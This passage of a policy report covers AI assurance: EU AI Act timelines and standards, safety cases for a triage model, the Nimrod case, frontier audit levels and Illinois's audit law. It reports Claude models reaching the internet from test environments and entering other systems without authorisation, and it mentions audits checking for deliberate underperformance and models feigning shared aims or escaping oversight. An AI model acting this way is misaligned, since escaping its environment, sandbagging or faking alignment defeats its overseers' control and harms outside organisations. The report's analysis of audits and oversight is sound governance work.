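Job screening is the odd case, because the law rates it as high-risk but requires only the least independent form of assessment. An engineer used to safety integrity levels would expect independence to rise with the rating. One practical defence is that Europe has few organisations qualified to assess AI, and sending them every hiring tool could create a long queue. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity the notified bodies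 have.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed delays in writing standards and in setting up national authorities. They confirmed that a type of system on the market before the deadline can stay there unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that first sells a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever doing the assessment.

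The standards are arriving slowly. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first one written for the Act, EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system. It mainly supports a single article of the Act and, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers management rather than product performance, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The matching standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May.

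To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in that case they will address the comments only in the next edition. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The delay in standards matters most for biometrics, because makers of high-risk biometric systems will have to use a notified body if standards or Commission specifications for the system itself are not ready by December 2027.

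### Systems whose uses change

A risk rating describes one use, and people often find new uses for software. The engineering firm's lawyers might start relying on the model's tags to decide which reports to hand over in a lawsuit, where a missed document could bring a court penalty. The model would make the same mistakes, but their consequences would have risen from low to high. Unless someone reassessed the risk, the firm would still check only a small sample occasionally.

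Supporters of risk ratings reply that this is a reason to rate the use rather than the model, as the FDA does. Bank supervisors advise extra analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

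These rules depend on somebody noticing the change. A manager who pastes twenty résumés into a general chatbot probably doesn't think of it as deploying a high-risk AI system. Organisations could catch some of these cases by asking staff once a year what they use each tool for, which is quick enough to do even for systems with the lowest rating. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, which is one reason some American laws single out developers by training compute and revenue rather than by use.

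### Developers who rate themselves

A company that rates the risk of its own system has a reason to rate it low. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that a system falling under Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask for the assessment. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty in the Omnibus but reduced the information providers must enter.

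The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this exemption hard to abuse in hiring. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads them to mean that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory, and notes that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The vendor of the résumé tool therefore could not avoid the rules by pointing out that recruiters choose whom to interview.

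Clear definitions help only if someone checks the ratings, which takes much less work than auditing every system. A regulator could draw a random sample of exempted systems from the database and give their descriptions, without the providers' conclusions, to outside assessors. If the assessors rated many of them high-risk, the regulator would know that providers were overusing the exemption. Disagreement among the assessors would mean that the categories were at fault.

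### Numbers made for hardware

The failure-rate bands suit parts that break at random, and learned systems mostly don't fail that way. Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, each of which fails on 1 in 100 occasions. If they fail independently, both will fail on only 1 in 10,000 occasions, so the second sensor makes the plant much safer. A hospital that runs two copies of the same triage model gains almost nothing from the second copy, because a description of symptoms that misleads one will usually mislead the other. Two models from different companies may do better, but they could have learned from much of the same text, so the hospital would have to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

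Engineers have never relied on failure rates alone for software. IEC 61508 calls for sound design methods, and aviation has done without software failure rates for decades. These methods depend on engineers being able to specify what the code should do and trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. In a neural network, the behaviour comes from learned weights. A single input may run nearly every line of the program, so a test that satisfies an aviation coverage rule could reveal almost nothing about how the model would behave for a different patient.

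A better reply is to rely less on the model. The hospital could add a short, conventional program that sends anyone with chest pain or a low oxygen reading straight to a nurse, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can specify that program completely and test it by the established methods, and the model's recommendations then affect only the remaining patients. The program won't catch emergencies that its designers did not foresee, so the hospital still needs evidence about the model. It also needs an argument for why the program, the nurse and the test results together make the system safe enough. A risk level cannot provide that argument, so the hospital needs an assurance case, which is meant to.

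## Assurance cases: a written argument for one system in one setting

Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when it argues that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to British disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

It was also a reaction against checklists. In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety observed that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date when they took effect or soon after. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, explain that Britain responded by making operators assess their own risks and justify their precautions.

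### The parts of the argument

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the writer of the case first has to define those words. One document specifies which pump, another defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to address each of the three hazards separately (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), so the top claim rests on three subclaims. The writer keeps dividing these until a test result or other evidence can support each piece directly.

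Most authors draw the assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with claims in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, definitions and other context in rounded boxes, and evidence in circles or ovals. A reader can start from any claim and trace what supports it.

Evidence needs an argument to connect it to a claim. For a test report, the argument explains why those tests, on those patients, bear on this use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want these arguments to be much stricter. Wherever possible, they want subclaims to guarantee the claim above them rather than just make it likely, because gaps in the reasoning are then easier to see. They also want the people writing a case to search for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail, and to record how they dealt with each one.

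### A case for the triage model

Suppose the hospital with the triage model has added the conventional program that picks out chest pain and low oxygen readings. Its top claim could be that, among adults who walk into Hospital A's emergency department, no more than 1 emergency in 100 waits longer than ten minutes to see a nurse. An emergency is a patient who, in the judgement of two doctors reading the full record afterwards, needed treatment at once. The case has three subclaims:

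1. The program puts every patient with chest pain or a low oxygen reading at the front of the queue. Engineers have tested every rule in it, and a check of past records shows that receptionists enter the readings.
2. The model puts at least 99 in 100 of the remaining emergencies at the front. In a silent trial it missed none of 299.
3. A nurse sees everyone at the front within ten minutes. Staff timed the queue for a month, including nights and weekends, and nobody at the front waited longer.

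If all three subclaims are true, the top claim follows, as long as nothing else can delay a patient. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of condition a side claim, and it needs its own evidence. Here the evidence could be an analysis of what else might go wrong, plus a drill showing that staff can sort patients on paper when the computers fail. Even then, the top claim is no more certain than the subclaims, and 299 trials without a failure give 95% confidence in the second subclaim.

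The team also has the vendor's good results from other hospitals, but these might look just as good if the model were useless at Hospital A. To judge evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One popular measure, for evidence e and claim c, is:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

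Suppose the vendor's results would look this good with probability 0.95 if the model works at Hospital A, and 0.80 if it doesn't. The weight is then 0.15 / 1.75, or about 0.09. A clean run of 299 emergencies has a probability of about 0.74 if the model misses 1 in 1,000 and 0.05 if it misses 1 in 100, which gives a weight of about 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby think rating the weight "low", "medium" or "high" is usually enough, without calculating it, because the benefit comes from asking how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

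A triage nurse reads the case and notices that all 299 patients in the trial described their symptoms in English. About 5% of the hospital's patients do not. This gap is an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. The team therefore runs the model on the notes of 120 past emergencies in which the patient needed an interpreter, and the model misses 12 of the emergencies.

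The team now has direct evidence that the model fails for this group. Such evidence is called a rebutting defeater. The overall miss rate could still be under 1 in 100, because the group is small, but the hospital decides it won't accept a 1-in-10 risk for these patients. It tells receptionists to send anyone who needs an interpreter straight to the front of the queue.

That solves the ranking problem but makes the front of the queue longer, so the month of timings no longer supports the third subclaim. The team times the queue again, finds that the nurse falls behind on Saturday nights, adds a second nurse to that shift and repeats the timing. Under Assurance 2.0, the team can stop when it has dealt with every doubt it knows about and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. It must also record the smaller doubts it has accepted.

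### Moving the model to another hospital

If Hospital B licenses the same model, it can copy the structure of the argument, but much less of the evidence.

| Part of the case | What differs at Hospital B | What Hospital B has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Receptionists don't measure oxygen, so that rule never runs | Keep the tests of the code, but start taking readings at reception |
| The model | Patients are older and receptionists write shorter notes | Run a new silent trial |
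| The nurse | One nurse covers two areas at night | Time the queue, and perhaps limit the claim to daytime |
| The side claim | Staff have no paper system to fall back on | Write one and practise using it |

A model that fails at Hospital B could easily have passed the trial at Hospital A, so that trial is weak evidence in the assurance case for Hospital B. Hospitals can also differ in less visible ways. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict which intensive care patients will die of COVID-19. Their results depend heavily on whom each hospital admits to intensive care, which changes with the number of free beds.

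A case can also go out of date while the model stays in the same setting. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the triage case, one condition would be the model's version. If the vendor updated the model, the second subclaim would lapse until Hospital A had repeated the trial.

### Methods for learned models and ethical claims

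GSN is a way to draw an argument, and a team using it still has to work out what evidence a learned model needs. AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a process for producing that evidence in six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and describe where it will operate.
2. Turn those into requirements that a developer can test. For example, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a rule that the box a car's software draws around each person may be at most 10% too large in any dimension.
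3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the finished model against the requirements.
6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for part of the argument. After a failure at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. If the model cannot meet a requirement under some conditions, the team may need new data or a different requirement.

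Applying AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a system that brakes for pedestrians, reports producing 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. The method is also meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them. A hospital that licenses a language model has no control over the third and fourth stages and would have to rely on what the vendor discloses.

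The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, applies the same kind of argument to ethical goals such as fairness and explainability. Its method is called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. A team states a goal, breaks it down into properties that the system or project must have, and attaches evidence to each. For the triage model, the goal might be to treat patients who need an interpreter fairly. The team would have to say whether that means equal miss rates, equal waiting times or something else. Chouldechova's result shows that the team may be unable to equalise every measure at once. Writing the argument down lets a patient group see the choice and object to it, though it doesn't settle which measure is right.

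### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated how this happened. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

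Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, returned to the subject in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The aircraft's manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod, few of whom knew it existed. About 40% of the risks in it were never properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He complains that people wrote military safety cases to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. He warns that GSN can have the same effect, because the author starts from the conclusion and works down.

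The engineer Nancy Leveson calls this problem confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook evidence against it. In the triage example, a team like that would have stopped after 299 clean trials.

Haddon-Cave nonetheless thinks safety cases are invaluable when used properly. His review concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. That is a judgement about one accident, though, and it is hard to know how many other accidents good cases have prevented.

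### Do safety cases work?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins research safety cases at York, yet in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost "poor". They found little more than interviews, literature reviews and accounts of projects that went well. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with whatever else engineers would do with the same time and money. Detailed standards for each industry are one serious alternative.

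Review is another weak point because reviewers usually know less about a system than its developers do, and may have to dig through old documents to find the argument (*LLMs as Judges*, 2025). For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees named subjectivity as one obstacle to judging how far to trust a case. That fits the complaint that reviewers disagree, but it doesn't show how often two reviewers of the same case reach different conclusions.

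Supporters have three main answers to these criticisms. The first is to have the argument challenged early and independently. Hawkins proposes that the author pause after each layer of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, and that outside reviewers come in at several points instead of only at the end. He demonstrates this on the insulin pump but does not test whether it produces safer pumps.

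Another answer is to make defeaters compulsory. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going as far as writing a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. Diemert and colleagues found in interviews that searching for defeaters was among the most common checks in practice, along with peer review and checklists. Requiring that search is therefore realistic, but the interviews can't show that it catches faults an ordinary review would miss.

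The third answer, to calculate how confident a reader should be, has fared worst. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 techniques for doing this and found examples of implausible results from nine. The proposers of only two of the 12 had assessed their technique empirically. A weighted average, which some of the techniques use, can easily give an implausible result. If the hospital were certain of its program and its nurses but had no confidence in the model, an equally weighted average would be 67%, even though the triage argument fails if any one of its subclaims does. Another method counts how many defeaters the author has answered out of the number raised, so an author who raises two trivial doubts and answers both scores two out of two.

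A cheap experiment could test the first two answers. Researchers could plant known faults in a safety case, give copies to 40 review teams and ask half of them to write a countercase. They would then count how many faults each team found and how often teams agreed on whether to accept the case. This would show whether looking for defeaters helps people find mistakes and how much the verdict depends on who reviews the case, but not whether safety cases save lives.

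### Cases for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model can't limit its claim to a single setting, such as one hospital's front desk. Even so, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the resulting work uses the name without following the method. Many of the draft cases start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case before training, for example by considering what information about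 weapons to leave out of the training data, and to keep it up to date until they retire the model.

Feakins and colleagues also question which harms count. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A triage model that occasionally delayed treatment at hundreds of hospitals might never cause that much harm at any one of them.

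Feakins and colleagues sketch a case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by addressing the dangers that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it could pretend to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards. This is more thorough than a set of tests before release, but the top claim is far broader than the one for the insulin pump. It doesn't specify users or a setting, and addressing two dangers doesn't show that there are no others. The evidence comes from general published research, so a developer would have to replace it with evidence about its own model.

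Broad claims are easy to defeat. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of a model for cyberattacks, and one claim is that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". One attack that went unnoticed for two days would disprove this. A developer that knew of such a defeater would have to answer it, reduce the risk, or record it as a doubt and accept it. The paper leaves practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough, so a developer could set its own pass mark, much as a company can rate its own system as low-risk.

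It would be better for each party to argue about what it knows. The model's developer could make the case for its training data, its security and its tests for dangerous abilities, which a hospital can't examine. The hospital could then cite that case as evidence and concentrate on its own patients, nurses and queue. But the hospital's argument would then depend on the developer's, so someone independent would need to check the developer's case first.

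## The case for deep audits of frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the safety and security claims of every frontier AI developer, which they define as a company whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Their proposal excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model, and only part of it applies to models whose weights anyone can download.

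Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if audits became common. The argument starts from a conflict of interest inside the developer. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release work for a company that wants to release it, and they may feel pressure to narrow their tests or approve the model early. Outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has already found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Those institutes tested models, but Brundage and colleagues think an auditor has to examine the whole company.

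### Four ways to miss the risk

An auditor could test a developer's public chatbot thoroughly and correctly find it safe, yet the finding could still mislead anyone who takes it as a verdict on the developer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it could stand for the whole, and they describe four kinds.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system, such as its public chatbot. The developer probably also has research models, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools. One of those tools might be a coding agent with permission to change the company's own servers, and the chatbot's good results are no evidence about that agent.

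The chatbot can also change while the model inside it stays the same, because its behaviour depends on filters, instructions, memory and the tools it can use. If, a week after the audit, the developer lets it send email or relaxes a filter that was blocking innocent questions, the auditor's results no longer describe the current product. The paper calls this configuration drift.

A third error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in a single conversation might still carry one out as an agent if the job is split into many innocent-looking steps. It can also be wrong to assume that a model with worrying tendencies makes the whole system unsafe, since strong controls can keep it fairly safe. The auditor therefore has to test the assembled system.

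The last error concerns security. The chatbot's login, usage limits and abuse monitoring may be excellent while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the chatbot's safeguards. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and the authors suspect many more cases.

These are arguments from examples, and the paper does not estimate how often each error happens. But later events support its main point. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor who examined only the public products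 would have had no reason to look at the testing where these incidents began.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions, all together. Hardware matters because training a large model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide from someone with complete records. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10^27 operations in the past year, but its records account for only 8 × 10^26. Unless the chips were idle for the rest of that time, the missing 2 × 10^26 operations could have trained a large model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Studying how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge everything else, because it shows who wrote each document and what they stood to gain.

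### The four AI Assurance Levels

Nobody could examine all of this in a few weeks, and some audits don't need to go so deep. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Each level includes the access allowed at the levels below it. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
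| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning visible and its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's own tests, extensive red-teaming, looking for deliberate underperformance, comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
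| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring of models and computing, review of major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; buildings and staff at short notice | Surprise inspections, checks for altered hardware, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

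An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the developer's statements. The audit can show that a model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that there are glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it can't uncover a second model that the developer hasn't disclosed. Some professions would not call such limited work an audit. In the sample conclusion, which is suitably modest, the auditor "found no evidence" in a three-week evaluation that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

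At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It can repeat a sample of the developer's tests to find out whether the developer reported only favorable results, and use interviews to find out whether managers followed their own release policy. It also confirms that the model under test is the one customers are using. But the auditor still examines only a sample, and assumes that the rest of the company is similar and that nobody is lying.

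AAL-3 requires little of that trust and should catch a large secret training run. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded and determined cheater. The paper compares it to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggests that the United States and China might need it if they ever agreed on common safety standards.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general because auditors can already do it. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. For the most advanced developers they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. That group might consist of companies that produced a system in the past year that was at most three months behind the best one at the time. These companies have the newest capabilities, which are the least understood, and a mistaken audit of them could do the most damage. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would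 give more confidence, but nobody yet has the tools for them.

Cost also influences the choice of level. The authors guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%, so cost is unlikely to stop the leading developers from reaching AAL-2. Protecting their trade secrets and agreeing on standard methods look harder than paying for the audits.

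Estimates of how much more an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit still rest on judgement. A developer could help settle the question by hiring separate teams to audit the same system at each level, then publishing what the AAL-2 team found that the AAL-1 team missed.

### From disclosure to audits: California and Illinois

American states began by making developers disclose more. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that AI changes so fast that early rules may be the wrong ones, but that waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. The report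 describes the law as a first step and warns that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating and assessing models.

New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two states do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

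The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

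From the same date, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, protects unreleased weights, and handles the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties and others in the same part of the Act, such as publishing a report on each new model and making no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

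The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can insist that auditors read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and advice on improving compliance
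- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy.

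If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the Act allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a large company, and bad publicity may matter more.

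The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in breadth, because it covers security, internal use and decision-making as well as the public product. Its depth is much less certain. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, repeat any of the developer's evaluations or work for a minimum length of time. An auditor might confirm that the developer ran every test it promised without checking whether those tests were any good, which would be shallower than AAL-1 on the technical side. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work. But the report must describe the methods used, so an informed reader may be able to work out roughly which level the audit reached.

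### Federal promises and bills

The federal government has so far relied on a promise, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI.

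As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers. Developers set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that those controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

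The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety policies for frontier models, are not among the six companies.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December they are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold the first board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

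These commitments are too loose to place on the AAL scale. Checking controls throughout training and deployment could be company-wide work, as in AAL-2. But the December statement describes a narrower job, which is to "monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 for a few weeks of testing on one model, which would be AAL-1 at best, or by bringing the auditor in for a year. Outsiders can tell which it has done only if the companies publish the terms, including how independent the auditor is.

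Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules, but the accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers the governance of frontier AI in its first title. The draft is not binding, and its terms can change before it becomes a bill, so it is too early to give it an assurance level.

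If the federal government sets its own rules, Illinois's Act lets developers comply by following those instead, provided the rules meet several conditions. One is that they require independent audits "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also be violating Illinois law. The accord as it stands would not meet the audit condition, because it imposes no requirements.

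### Harms below the threshold

The Center for Democracy and Technology objects that a focus on catastrophic risk overlooks everyday harms. Under the Illinois definition, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, that would not count, so an auditor could find the company fully compliant even if this happened every week.

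The objection has less force against the original proposal. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and what they call emergent social phenomena, which include emotional dependence on AI and help with self-harm. They say the California and New York laws leave out the last category entirely. They also compared their list with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and it covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm.

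That list is broad, but the second exception is a large one for everyday harms. The paper also excludes slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Nor will an audit of a frontier developer show whether an employer's résumé tool is fair to applicants. The paper acknowledges this and calls for separate audits of particular uses alongside the ones it proposes. The two kinds of audit could still compete for money and skilled people, so a legislature that focuses only on frontier developers may leave particular uses unaudited.

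### Too few auditors

A frontier audit requires expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes in biological or nuclear weapons. Few organisations have all of this expertise. Many of the people who know frontier models best also own shares in the companies that make them. When six companies give themselves 28 days to hire auditors, some may choose firms that can review paperwork but know little about testing models.

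Brundage and colleagues answer that no single firm needs every skill. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for each part, and a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit. Illinois allows a similar arrangement. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm with the right subcontractors could qualify.

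There are also few developers to audit, and Illinois has left time to train auditors before 2028. The shortage of auditors is therefore a good reason to start with AAL-1 and to be wary of the accord's hurried deadline. It is a weaker reason to abandon audits, since firms are unlikely to train many auditors until there is demand for them.

### Grading companies against their own promises

A more serious problem is that the Illinois auditor measures each developer largely against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose one company promises to test its strongest model every month for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and misses two months. Another promises to test "when appropriate" and does so once a year. The first company has departed from its framework and could face a penalty. The second may get a clean report despite testing far less, which gives developers an incentive to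 make vaguer promises.

Supporters can point to limits on this. A framework has to address all ten topics, including how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. It is also public, so customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken its commitments unnoticed. The argument for SB 53 also applies here: if nobody yet knows which practices work best, the law should let companies try different ones and collect evidence on the results.

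These replies show that the audit could be useful, but they don't remove the incentive. The Act requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach. The auditor recommends ways to comply better, and need not address whether the developer's promises are strong enough.

Brundage and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for success. Such an auditor could report that the second company had kept its promise but that the promise was inadequate.

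Illinois could move in that direction once it has seen some audits. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, its emergency management agency must report on frontier AI safety and recommend any changes to the Act. The agency may have the first redacted audit reports by then, and it could use the best practices from them to propose a minimum standard for everyone.

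## The case that audits protect companies more than the public

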